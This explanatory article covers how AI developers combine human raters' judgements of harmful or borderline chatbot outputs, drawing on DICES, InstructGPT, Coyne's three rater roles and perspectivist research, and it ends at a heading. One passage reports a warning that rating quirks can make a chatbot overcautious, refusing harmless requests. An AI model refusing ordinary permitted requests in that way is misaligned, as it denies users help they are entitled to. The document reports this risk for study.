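# Combining diverse human judgements to assess borderline or harmful AI outputs

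## What raters judge and why they disagree

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay people, called raters (or "annotators" in many papers), to judge what those systems produce. Raters often judge whether a reply is harmful, meaning that it would help someone commit a crime, encourage self-harm, spread a dangerous falsehood or demean a group of people. An item is the prompt, reply or whole conversation that a rater judges. A panel is the set of raters whose answers about an item the developer combines, usually into a single verdict such as "harmful" or "safe".

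Almost everyone agrees that step-by-step instructions for a bomb are harmful and that a soup recipe is not. Borderline items are those on which competent, attentive raters disagree, such as a cruel joke, a frank answer about drug doses, or a polite reply to a conspiracy theorist. They pose a practical problem, because the developer has to choose a label, and a philosophical one, because it is unclear what would make one side's answer right.

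### Where the ratings go

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use ratings to label training data, to supply the reward during training and to evaluate the resulting model.

The reward comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better or less harmful. The developer then trains the model to give each reply a score, adjusting it until the scores fit the choices. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance. The reward model can then score millions of replies that nobody has read, while the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that score high.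 Faults in the ratings also pass through the reward model to the chatbot. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, warn that quirks in how people use rating scales can make a chatbot so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.

A safety classifier is a separate model that filters a chatbot's prompts or replies by sorting them into safe and harmful. It is trained to reproduce the verdicts paired with its training examples, and the panel that gives those verdicts may be very small. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), the panel was three specialists in AI safety. Before starting the full job, each rated 50 sample items as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, and they then discussed their differences until they agreed on the ambiguous items.

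Developers also test finished models by sending them a set of prompts and counting the harmful replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the extra instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer product, 96.34% of the model's replies were harmless, compared with 97.46% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts to describe how the new model's behaviour differed from the old one's.

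Language models now do much of this rating. OpenAI scores replies to requests for disallowed content with an automated grader, or "autograder". For the classifier data in *Aegis2.0* (2025), three language models voted on whether each reply was safe, and the majority set the label.

People then check the AI judge. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompt and reply, and all three agreed on 948 of them, about 90%. But one person marked 161 pairs harmful, the other 103, and the judge 163. A developer who had hired only the first person would conclude that the judge flags about as often as a person does, whereas to a developer who had hired only the second, it would seem to flag nearly 60% too often.

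### One reply, three raters

DICES, a public collection of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, includes one in which a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. According to Oesterling and colleagues, the chatbot answers kindly, talks about the wonders of nature, and changes the subject by asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Raters disagreed about whether this response was safe.

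The part of DICES that they studied has 123 raters for every conversation, which is rare. A developer would usually send the exchange to three, who each read it alone, with a page of instructions, and pick "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose two pick "unsafe" and one picks "safe", so the data file records "unsafe". If the developer keeps only that verdict, the dissenting answer is lost, and the label trains a classifier in the same way as a unanimous verdict on bomb-making. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), where three trained raters judged 3,000 replies, two matching votes fixed the final label just as three did. If the developer instead used a label like the one in our example as a reward, it would lower the score of friendly changes of subject, and with enough similar labels the chatbot would drift towards contradicting its users.

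### Four reasons for the same split

Carelessness is the simplest explanation. Raters tire, skim, or misread the task. Raters in DICES are supposed to judge whether the chatbot's response is safe, but Oesterling and colleagues found some who marked conversations unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even where the chatbot had answered well. They identified these raters by fitting a short list of readable rules to each rater's answers and comparing those rules with ones fitted to the experts' answers. Someone who sees "flat Earth" and clicks "unsafe" may have made this mistake, in which case clearer instructions would change the answer.

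Raters sometimes disagree because the item leaves out a fact they need. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with a request to research the tactics of child groomers, the model assumed good intent and went into detail. Anthropic thought this was too generous because an offender could have made the same request. Raters who picture a worried parent will judge the response differently from those who picture an offender, although they would agree if they knew who was asking. The instructions can also leave out information that raters need. The DICES guidelines do not make clear whether changing the subject counts as a safe response, and some raters rejected it although the experts who supplied the dataset's reference labels accepted it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec's *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the item ("impossibility") from gaps in the instructions ("ambiguity")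 because rewriting the instructions cannot supply facts missing from the item.

Two raters can also see the same harm and think it equally bad, but set different thresholds for reporting it. Mishra and colleagues model this by giving item *i* a true severity V_i, which nobody can observe directly. Rater *j* perceives it as f_j(V_i), where f_j stands for that rater's way of seeing harm. A separate response function gives the probability that a rater who perceives that much harm reports a score of *k* or higher. Raters who share the same f but have different response functions differ only in threshold. For example, both might put the flat-Earth reply at 3 out of 10 for harm, while one reports anything above 2 and the other anything above 5. The 161 and 103 harmful marks in the audit of the AI judge are consistent with a difference in threshold, but totals alone cannot prove it. Proof would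 require checking that the stricter person marked everything the more lenient one did.

Disagreements over values are the hardest to resolve. One rater may believe that leaving a falsehood unchallenged does real damage, while another believes that correcting a stranger is condescending and that a belief about the shape of the Earth hurts nobody. They would still disagree if they were well rested and the question were clearer. Expertise doesn't remove such differences either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), disagreement among experts assessing mental-health safety was "framework-based and normative" and could not be reduced to demographics.

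Disagreements about ambiguous wording can't be sharply separated from disagreements about values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making this vague rule precise requires choosing whose idea of freedom to write down, so raters who seem to disagree about its wording are disagreeing about values.

All four produce the same record, a 2 to 1 split. If every rater would call an item safe on reflection, but each independently slips one time in ten, three raters will split this way in 27% of cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.9). Three people drawn at random will split just as often if nobody slips, but nine people in ten sincerely call the item safe and one in ten sincerely calls it harmful. Every other pattern of votes is also equally frequent in the two cases. A thousand more votes on the item would not help tell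 them apart, since both would settle at 90% safe and 10% harmful.

Asking the same rater again might show whether a judgement was a slip or a conviction, since raters should usually correct a slip the second time but repeat a judgement they believe in. Harvey and colleagues recommend this for subjective tasks, but cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, reported doing it, though many of those papers will not have used raters at all. Guessing at the cause of disagreement can also harm raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of people, when the likelier fault lay in the instructions or the items.

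### Why borderline items matter more than clear ones

None of this much affects the verdict on clear items. If a share *p* of the possible raters would call an item harmful, a panel of three drawn at random will call it harmful by majority vote with probability 3p² − 2p³. When *p* is 2%, that probability is about 1 in 850. When *p* is 40%, it is 35%, and two panels drawn separately from the same population would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time.

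Published agreement figures show the same contrast. Researchers usually report kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *SimpleSafetyTests*, a suite aimed at critical risks, all three raters agreed on 92% of replies, with a kappa of 0.83. Kappa was 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which used a deliberately borderline set of prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. Raters agreed most on prompts that were completely harmful or completely safe. When they disagreed, their ratings were typically one step apart on a four-point scale, which fits different thresholds at least as well as opposed values.

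New raters in the same study also reversed the original published label of 27.5% of the prompts. The rate would likely be lower for ordinary items, because selecting a classifier's apparent mistakes also selects items whose original label was wrong. Kappa values from different studies are only roughly comparable. For example, the ratings of the 1,050 pairs in the audit of the AI judge give a kappa of 0.72 if the estimate of chance agreement accounts for how rare harmful replies were, and 0.87 if it does not.

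High agreement across a whole dataset may therefore mean little for its borderline items, especially since safety datasets over-sample the clear extremes, as Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) observe in *PLURIHARMS*. AI raters also disagree. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons, and any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items.

These differences between raters are large compared with the differences developers report between models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 1.1 percentage points apart in Anthropic's test of harmful requests, while the two people who checked the AI judge were 5.5 points apart in the share of replies they called harmful. The two gaps were measured on different materials. A strict or lenient judge also has fairly little effect on a comparison between two models if the same judge grades both, but it would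 change the absolute figure of 96% harmless.

### What developers disclose about their raters

Knowing who drew the line would help readers interpret such a figure, but developers' own documents provide little information about this. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has one paragraph on the subject. It says the company works with "data work platforms" to engage people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and requires the platforms to share its commitment to fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. The paragraph doesn't include the number of workers, their countries or demographics, or how many people rate each item. Anthropic repeated it almost word for word in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) already had a section under the same heading, "Crowd workers".

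OpenAI describes its autograder but not the people who rate outputs. Its September 2026 overview of GPT-6 Astra adds that the more challenging test requests came from real use and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful replies, but this doesn't identify the raters either.

This lack of disclosure is longstanding. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the people who do the work as largely anonymous and mostly based in the Global South, and notes that statistics about them are often proprietary. *AEGIS* (2024) shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It reports that about twelve people at a time labelled its safety dataset over three months, and that all of them lived in the United States, four with backgrounds in engineering and eight in creative writing. These details let readers see how narrow the panel was.

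## What a panel's verdict is meant to stand for

Judging whether a panel was well chosen, or whether its verdict was right, requires knowing what the verdict stands for. Twelve raters who all live in the United States, like those who labelled the AEGIS dataset, are a poor guide to what people worldwide consider harmful, but where they live matters much less if their job is only to apply a company's written policy. Steve Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely state what the verdict stands for and that they rely on three different answers, often within one project. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the reward-model training described above.

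### Three roles for a rater

Coyne calls the first role "extension". A chatbot's designers have views about what it should say but can't read every reply, so they hire people to judge as they would have judged. They should pick raters who tend to reproduce the designers' judgements and drop those who diverge too far. The question put to raters can refer openly to company policy. To check the ratings, the designers can compare them with "gold" labels, their own answers for a sample of items, or see how well the raters agree with one another. A majority verdict is usually enough, since the raters are all trying to reproduce the same judgements and dissent is mostly noise. The designers are free to overrule any verdict they dislike.

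In the second role, raters supply evidence about something the designers don't know, so ignoring them would be irrational. Sometimes the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a drug dose in a reply is dangerous. The developer then needs raters who know the subject and a question that prompts them to use that knowledge. Agreement among these raters is a good sign because they are all judging the same fact. Condorcet's theorem, which describes when majorities get facts right, may justify taking the majority's answer.

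Evidence can also concern what a community thinks, for example whether people find a joke offensive. For such questions, Coyne wants either a representative sample or a few people who are unusually good at sensing what others think. He advises against gold labels and agreement scores, since a divided community ought to produce divided ratings. He also advises keeping the share of raters who gave each answer, known as a soft label, rather than reducing the ratings to one verdict, because that share is what the developer is trying to measure.

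Coyne's example question asks whether the community would find the output offensive. That question better suits panelists chosen for predicting community opinion well; members of a representative sample should give their own opinions. If a community splits 60 to 40, every member of the sample could correctly answer that most people would object, and the data would show unanimity.

The third role is authority, where raters matter because of who they are rather than the evidence they give. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the company a reason to act even if it disagrees. Its members should be randomly drawn from the public or representative of it, and they should be asked what the system ought to be allowed to do. Gold labels and agreement scores are again unsuitable. How to count the votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the default,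 especially when people who lose one vote can win others, but Coyne thinks giving a minority group extra weight may sometimes be justified. His main example from research is jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose predicted votes count and in what proportion.

Suppose three raters split 2 to 1 for "unsafe" on the chatbot's friendly reply to the flat-Earth believer. If their job is to apply the designers' judgement to new cases, at least one of them has misread that judgement, and a designer can quickly settle which answer is right. If they are giving evidence about harm, the split is weak support for "unsafe". If they are being surveyed for their opinions, the split is a very rough estimate, and the developer needs to ask more people. If they have the authority to decide, the majority's verdict stands and the reply is treated as unsafe.

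### Roles that conflict

Coyne thinks combining authority with extension is inconsistent. Raters can't independently represent the public if a company selects them for agreeing with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they deviate.

Using a panel as both an extension of the designers' judgement and a source of evidence also usually fails, because the two roles have different aims. A rater who disagrees with the designers because she knows more than they do provides useful evidence, but she can't stand in for them. The roles are compatible when the designers themselves want to follow the facts or community opinion, in which case they should choose raters who are good at judging those things.

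A panel's verdict can be evidence of the truth and also have authority. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected. A rater may still find it awkward to look for the truth and represent a constituency at the same time.

The best-documented case of a panel meant to extend the researchers' own judgement is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors. To select them, the researchers had candidates flag sensitive text and rank replies, then compared the results with their own answers, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote the instructions and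 answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

Coyne quotes Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But Ouyang and colleagues also name the contractors, whose choices directly produced the data, and the customers, whose prompts determined what the contractors saw. They say they aren't claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Extension therefore describes how they hired contractors better than it describes their account of what the system ended up aligned to.

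Parts of the process also worked against extension. Candidates had to say which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. Coyne takes this as a search for knowledge the researchers lacked. He also complains that an instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whose standard to use. This is a little unfair, because the instructions for the final evaluations define "harmless" in detail, covering physical, psychological and social harm as well as damage to property, the environment and institutions. His complaint better fits the guidance on borderline cases. There, raters are asked to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so they rely on their own preferences in cases the policy doesn't settle.

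The screening doesn't seem to have made the raters more uniform either. They agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group hired without the screening test. Most comparisons had a rating from only one contractor, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data which items the contractors disagreed on.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and, at each step, to pick the more harmful of two replies. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. Coyne notes that Anthropic chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, didn't filter them by agreement, and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". He classes this as evidence, although he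 thinks a Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the workers' judgements with the researchers' own.

It isn't clear what the evidence was about. Writing sophisticated conversations doesn't make someone an expert on harm or make a group representative. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) object that the dataset left "harmless" open to interpretation but made no provision for who the interpreters were. But Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training technique and said they weren't trying to define harmlessness, so the omission is easier to excuse than it would be in a finished product.

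Confusion about roles can also mislead the public. If a company advertises its raters as independent experts or as speaking for the public, but keeps control of the results, it appears to share responsibility for harmful outputs with them while still holding nearly all of it. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work on information technology.

### Inviting opinions or applying a policy

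What a panel's verdict stands for depends largely on the raters' instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite raters' own views, from prescriptive ones, which ask raters to apply a single view that the developer has written down. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company enforcing its rules needs prescriptive ones.

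Prescriptive instructions suit extension, and descriptive ones suit surveys of opinion and most uses of authority. But the two distinctions don't coincide, because someone other than the company can write the policy. In a method called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, which may be chosen to be representative, selects written principles and an AI system applies them. Coyne points out that the AI system then extends that group's judgement rather than the company's.

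Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
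| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the observed 73.9% is only a little better. The control group is the most instructive for developers. Its members had an official-sounding question and a definition, yet they agreed no better than people giving personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. A developer who supplies a one-line definition of "harmful" has therefore probably collected personal opinions. The experiment used tweets instead of chatbot replies. The high agreement shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are right.

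Each approach has drawbacks. Written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the view that a dataset encodes, and the developer can use disagreement to spot a careless rater or an unclear rule. But the guidelines take effort to write and learn, and they never cover every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages, according to a leak in 2021. Descriptive ratings work like a survey, so each item needs dozens or hundreds of raters. Röttger and colleagues mention one project with 641 raters that could cover only 15 items.

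Many developers do something in between. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. They found that 48 used a simple majority to resolve disagreements, nine excluded the items on which raters disagreed, and 78 gave no information about rater demographics. They argue that majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and that consensus reflects it. Those assumptions are reasonable when raters are applying a policy, but not when the aim is to record a range of opinion.

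### The case against a single true label

Perspectivists reject those assumptions for many tasks. They treat disagreement among raters as information to keep instead of noise to remove. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) is an early statement of this view. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which keeps the different perspectives only while collecting ratings, from a strong version, which carries them into the AI system's output.

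The fullest argument is in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), which argues that some questions have no single correct answer, either because the developer has left the question vague or because reasonable people who understand it still disagree. The paper also argues that developers confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the group that a comment attacks and understand its context better than the other raters, in which case the average answer is the prejudiced one.

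Majority voting also removes dissent selectively. If the same 30% of raters object to every item in a set and the other 70% never do, none of the verdicts reflect the objectors' view.

Perspectivists add that disagreement extends beyond matters of taste. For example, raters disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. A plausible explanation is that they were thinking about the person who would be punished. If so, the "true" label depends partly on what raters believe the developer will do with it.

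This does not make every answer valid. A rater who passes the flat-Earth reply because he believes the Earth is flat has made a mistake, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* accepts that some disagreement comes from such mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues agree that there are limits, so that a painting of a bird can be labelled a "painting" or a "bird" but not a "cat". They criticise fellow perspectivists for leaving these limits unstated, particularly on social questions, where they are hardest to draw.

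One objection to perspectivism is that a working system still has to make a single decision. A filter blocks a message or lets it through, and a chatbot sends one reply. Fleisig and colleagues concede much of this, and note that most perspectivist papers still test their systems against majority labels, partly because researchers lack other ways to score a single output.

When raters disagree, a developer can give different users different systems. But a chatbot that adapted to the flat-Earth believer might confirm his belief, and the developer would still have to decide when to allow that. The developer can also look for an output that satisfies both sides. If one rater wants a reply free of discrimination and another wants a short one, the chatbot can give a reply that is both. It could also correct the flat-Earth believer kindly. This works less well when one rater wants a request answered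 and another wants it refused.

Developers need a rule for turning ratings into a decision, but that doesn't justify discarding the individual ratings beforehand. A developer who keeps the full split can block medical advice when 20% of raters call it harmful, block crude jokes only when 60% do, and change those thresholds later, which isn't possible if only majority verdicts were stored. The split doesn't provide a reason for choosing 20% or 60%, however, or for letting the company make that choice alone.

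### Can a paid, unelected panel have authority?

Coyne would give the public a say in some of these choices, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is not in doubt, but he thinks refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the company should seek binding input from the community.

Nobody elects raters, however, and the company that pays them can replace them. Coyne agrees that a lone rater has no authority over anyone. He thinks a group can acquire some if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. He draws the first condition from philosophers who would choose legislators by lot. In support of the second, he points out that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, so an organisation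 can create a role that has power over it.

Paying raters seems a weak objection by itself, since legislators are paid too. It matters more whether raters can lose the work by giving unwelcome answers. Under a hiring test like InstructGPT's, candidates who disagree too often with the researchers are unlikely to get the work.

Random selection is harder to achieve than Coyne's argument might imply. People volunteer for rating work, and Fleisig and colleagues report that American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, are disproportionately white and young. Even if a pool of a thousand people mirrors a country, only three of them might rate each item, and two such trios will often contradict each other on a borderline item, as the earlier calculation showed. Over thousands of similar items these chance differences partly even out, which may be good enough for training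 a reward model, but it gives any single verdict little authority.

Consent also gives only the company a reason to comply, not users or people harmed by the outputs. Coyne acknowledges that nobody except the designers has consented, so for everyone else the panel's claim to authority depends entirely on how representative it is. For a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, someone must decide which population the panel should represent. The company still writes the question and chooses how to count the answers, and the dress-code experiment suggests that wording alone can shift the result.

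Coyne's two conditions are best read as a standard that a company could meet if it drew a large panel at random and promised in advance to follow its decisions. Buying ratings in the ordinary way doesn't meet it. One argument against trying to meet it is that, as Coyne observes, extension keeps responsibility for harm with the developer, whereas evidence and authority spread it.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

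When a panel has real authority, its verdict settles the question, just as a parliament's vote settles a speed limit. Critics can ask only whether the procedure was fair and the decision within reasonable bounds, not whether the verdict was accurate. In the other roles, accuracy requires a reference standard, which is something outside the panel to check its verdict against, such as a fact, a policy or a population's opinion. These standards can conflict. The flat-Earth reply might cause no actual harm, break a policy that requires chatbots to correct falsehoods, and seem fine to 60% of the public.

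A panel's verdict may be meant to get a fact right, such as whether a dose is dangerous. Pharmacology settles that question, and a unanimous panel can get it wrong. For many harms, the facts lie in the future and depend on who reads the output. The InstructGPT researchers stopped asking raters whether outputs were "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how people would use them. When a verdict is meant to be factually correct, Coyne thinks the panel should include a wide range of people, since those who would suffer a harm may be the only ones to foresee it. Their numbers on the panel needn't match their share of the population.

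A verdict can instead be correct under a policy, which a developer can check by asking the people who wrote it. Coyne thinks worries about diversity are misplaced when raters merely extend the designers' judgement. Röttger and colleagues disagree, and they have the better argument for borderline items, because no policy covers everything. Raters fill the gaps with their own judgement, and a narrow panel will fill them all the same way.

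Finally, a panel can accurately reflect a population's opinion. This requires proportional representation, and the check should cover how opinion splits as well as which side wins. Suppose that 60% of a population would call an item harmful, compared with 90% of one panel and 45% of another. Only the first panel gets the majority right, but the second is closer to the population's split, missing by 15 percentage points rather than 30. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, also ranks the second panel as closer. It is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, it is 0.31 for the first panel and 0.05 for the second.

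## Choosing the raters and how many to ask

A representative panel includes each group in proportion to its share of the population, so it suits measuring public opinion or giving the public a say. A diverse panel deliberately includes a larger share of people from small groups than the population has, so that there are enough of them to show what each group thinks. The two are easy to confuse because recruiters use the same traits, such as age, gender and ethnicity, to build both.

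Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population, and 60% of its members would call a certain joke harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. The rate for the whole population is then 24%. A representative panel of 100 contains ten members of the group, and its estimate of the group's rate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. A panel with 50 people from the group and 50 from outside it cuts that error to about 7 points, but its raw average would be around 40% rather than 24%. The developer can correct this by weighting, which means multiplying each side's rate by its share of the population and adding the results (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%). The weighted figure is less precise than the representative panel's, and about as precise as one from 64 raters recruited in proportion.

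A diverse panel therefore suits a developer who wants to find harms that only some people would notice, or to learn whether groups judge differently. A developer who recorded who the raters were can also weight their ratings to estimate public opinion, though weighting can't make up for the missing views of people who never sign up for rating work.

### Recruiting the DICES panels

DICES, the collection that contains the flat-Earth conversation, is the best-documented attempt to assess chatbot safety with a diverse panel. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) drew two sets from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They used the larger set to compare raters in two countries and the smaller to compare groups of raters within one country.

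| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in India and the US | 123, all in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Division of work | Each rater saw part of the set | Every rater saw the whole set |
| Raters flagged as unreliable | 13 | 19 |

For the smaller set, the researchers set quotas by age and ethnicity, treating demographic traits as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. They aimed for ten raters in each of the 12 combinations of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Quotas for combined traits, which the later image dataset DIVE also uses, prevent a panel in which, say, nearly all the older raters are white. But each added trait multiplies the number of combinations. With the same number of raters, splitting by gender as well would leave five people per combination, and adding three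 levels of education would leave fewer than two.

Recruitment missed the quotas. Of the 123 raters, 56 belonged to Generation Z and only 31 to Generation X or older, while 16 described themselves as multiracial, which wasn't one of the four planned groups. By design, White raters made up about a quarter of the panel, far below their share of the US population, so an unweighted DICES majority shouldn't be read as American opinion.

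If every rater sees every item, a difference between two conversations' ratings can't come from different people having judged them, and researchers can compare any two raters on the same material. But the median time was two minutes per conversation, so a typical rater would need almost 12 hours for the full set.

Finally, Aroyo and colleagues screened the raters for quality, looking for people who often took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and for people who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 raters and reported results for the other 104. The published data include all 123, with the 19 flagged, which is why some papers report 123 raters and others 104. Some give 120, which was the recruitment target. Any other figure presumably reflects a different filter.

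The filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may simply have rushed more, and the numbers are small. Still, a developer who sets quotas for raters should check them again after screening.

Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. A "yes" to any question counted as an "unsafe" rating. Of the ratings from the 104 raters, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure". The raters' majority verdict differed from the label from Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. In almost all of these, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A large and varied panel is thus a poor substitute for experts if the aim is to apply the experts' policy, although the comparison doesn't show which group judged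 harm better.

### How many raters an item needs

Most projects use three to five raters per item. If 30% of a population finds an item harmful, the majority of a random panel of three will rate it harmful 21.6% of the time. This falls to 16% with five raters, about 8% with 11, and about 2% with 25.

Those figures matter to a developer who wants the panel to reproduce the population's majority verdict. If the aim is instead to find out whether a sizeable minority objects, a panel of three will contain nobody from the 30% in about a third of cases. A panel of 25 will almost always contain several of them but will still return "safe", so the developer has to look at the split as well as the verdict.

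Claims about particular groups need many more raters. Suppose three raters from one group judge an item and all say "harmful". A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates in the group that are reasonably compatible with this result. Here it runs from 29% to 100%, so most of the group might consider the item harmless. If thirty out of thirty say "harmful", it runs from 88% to 100%. When *n* raters are unanimous, the lower end of the exact interval is 0.025^(1/n), the rate at which such unanimity would occur only 2.5% of the time. DICES planned for ten raters from each combination of age and ethnicity. If all ten say "harmful", the interval runs from 69% to 100%, and if they split evenly, it runs from 19% to 81%. All of these intervals assume that the raters are drawn at random from their group, which volunteers are not.

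Comparing two groups is harder still. If 22 raters from each group split about evenly on a conversation, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. Averaging over 350 conversations removes some of this noise, but it doesn't add raters. If the 22 raters from one group happen to be stricter than that group as a whole, they will probably be stricter throughout the set.

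### More items or more raters per item

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 items or 100 ratings on each of ten items. The table shows the typical error under each plan if a different person gives every rating, raters call items harmful 40% of the time on average, and this rate varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

| Items | Raters per item | Error in the average harm rate | Error in the rate for one evenly split item |
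|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points | 50 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | 16 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points | 5 points |

The developer should collect only a few ratings per reply and cover more replies when estimating how often a chatbot produces harmful ones, since each new reply adds information about the chatbot. Finding out how opinion divides on particular replies requires many raters for each.

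Published results conflict partly because they concern different goals. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied how to rank systems, and found that rating documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. It didn't compare either approach with ten or a hundred ratings per document. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that Dorner and Hardt also found that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, it can be better to use a large budget for more items than for more ratings per item.

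Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, favour more raters when a model is supposed to match the spread of human answers. They simulated one model that matched people's ratings perfectly and another with slightly distorted ratings, then calculated how much data a test would need to tell them apart. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. The average gap between a model's score and the raters' mean score, for example, needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items. But adding items helped more when the test only counted how often one model came closer to the raters than the other, because small changes in an item's average rarely alter which model is closer.

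In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this work to ratings in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and again found that adding raters improved the reliability of comparisons more than adding items did. They also found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could capture the spread of opinion, provided each item had more than ten ratings.

Both sets of simulations treated ratings of different items as unrelated. But real raters judge many items, and a strict rater is likely to be strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling whole raters from existing datasets. In one dataset, people had judged social media comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches intact raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for a comparison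 of two models' accuracy against majority verdicts.

The best number of raters also varied widely between datasets. For the same accuracy comparison, the social media comments needed one rater per item, while DICES needed 40, with 5,000 ratings in total. Comparing how closely two models matched the raters' distribution of answers on DICES took only 1,000 ratings, but with 100 raters per item. In all these tests, the worse model had 30% of its ratings randomly altered, so smaller differences between models would require more data.

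*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. This requires identifying the divisive items in advance. In that study, predictions based on an item's content correlated only moderately with the actual spread of ratings, and the models often underestimated disagreement on the items where raters were most opposed. Starting with three raters and adding more only if they disagree would also miss some divisive items. An item that 30% of people find harmful would get three "safe" ratings 34% of the time, and would then get no more raters.

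### Sending items to the raters most likely to object

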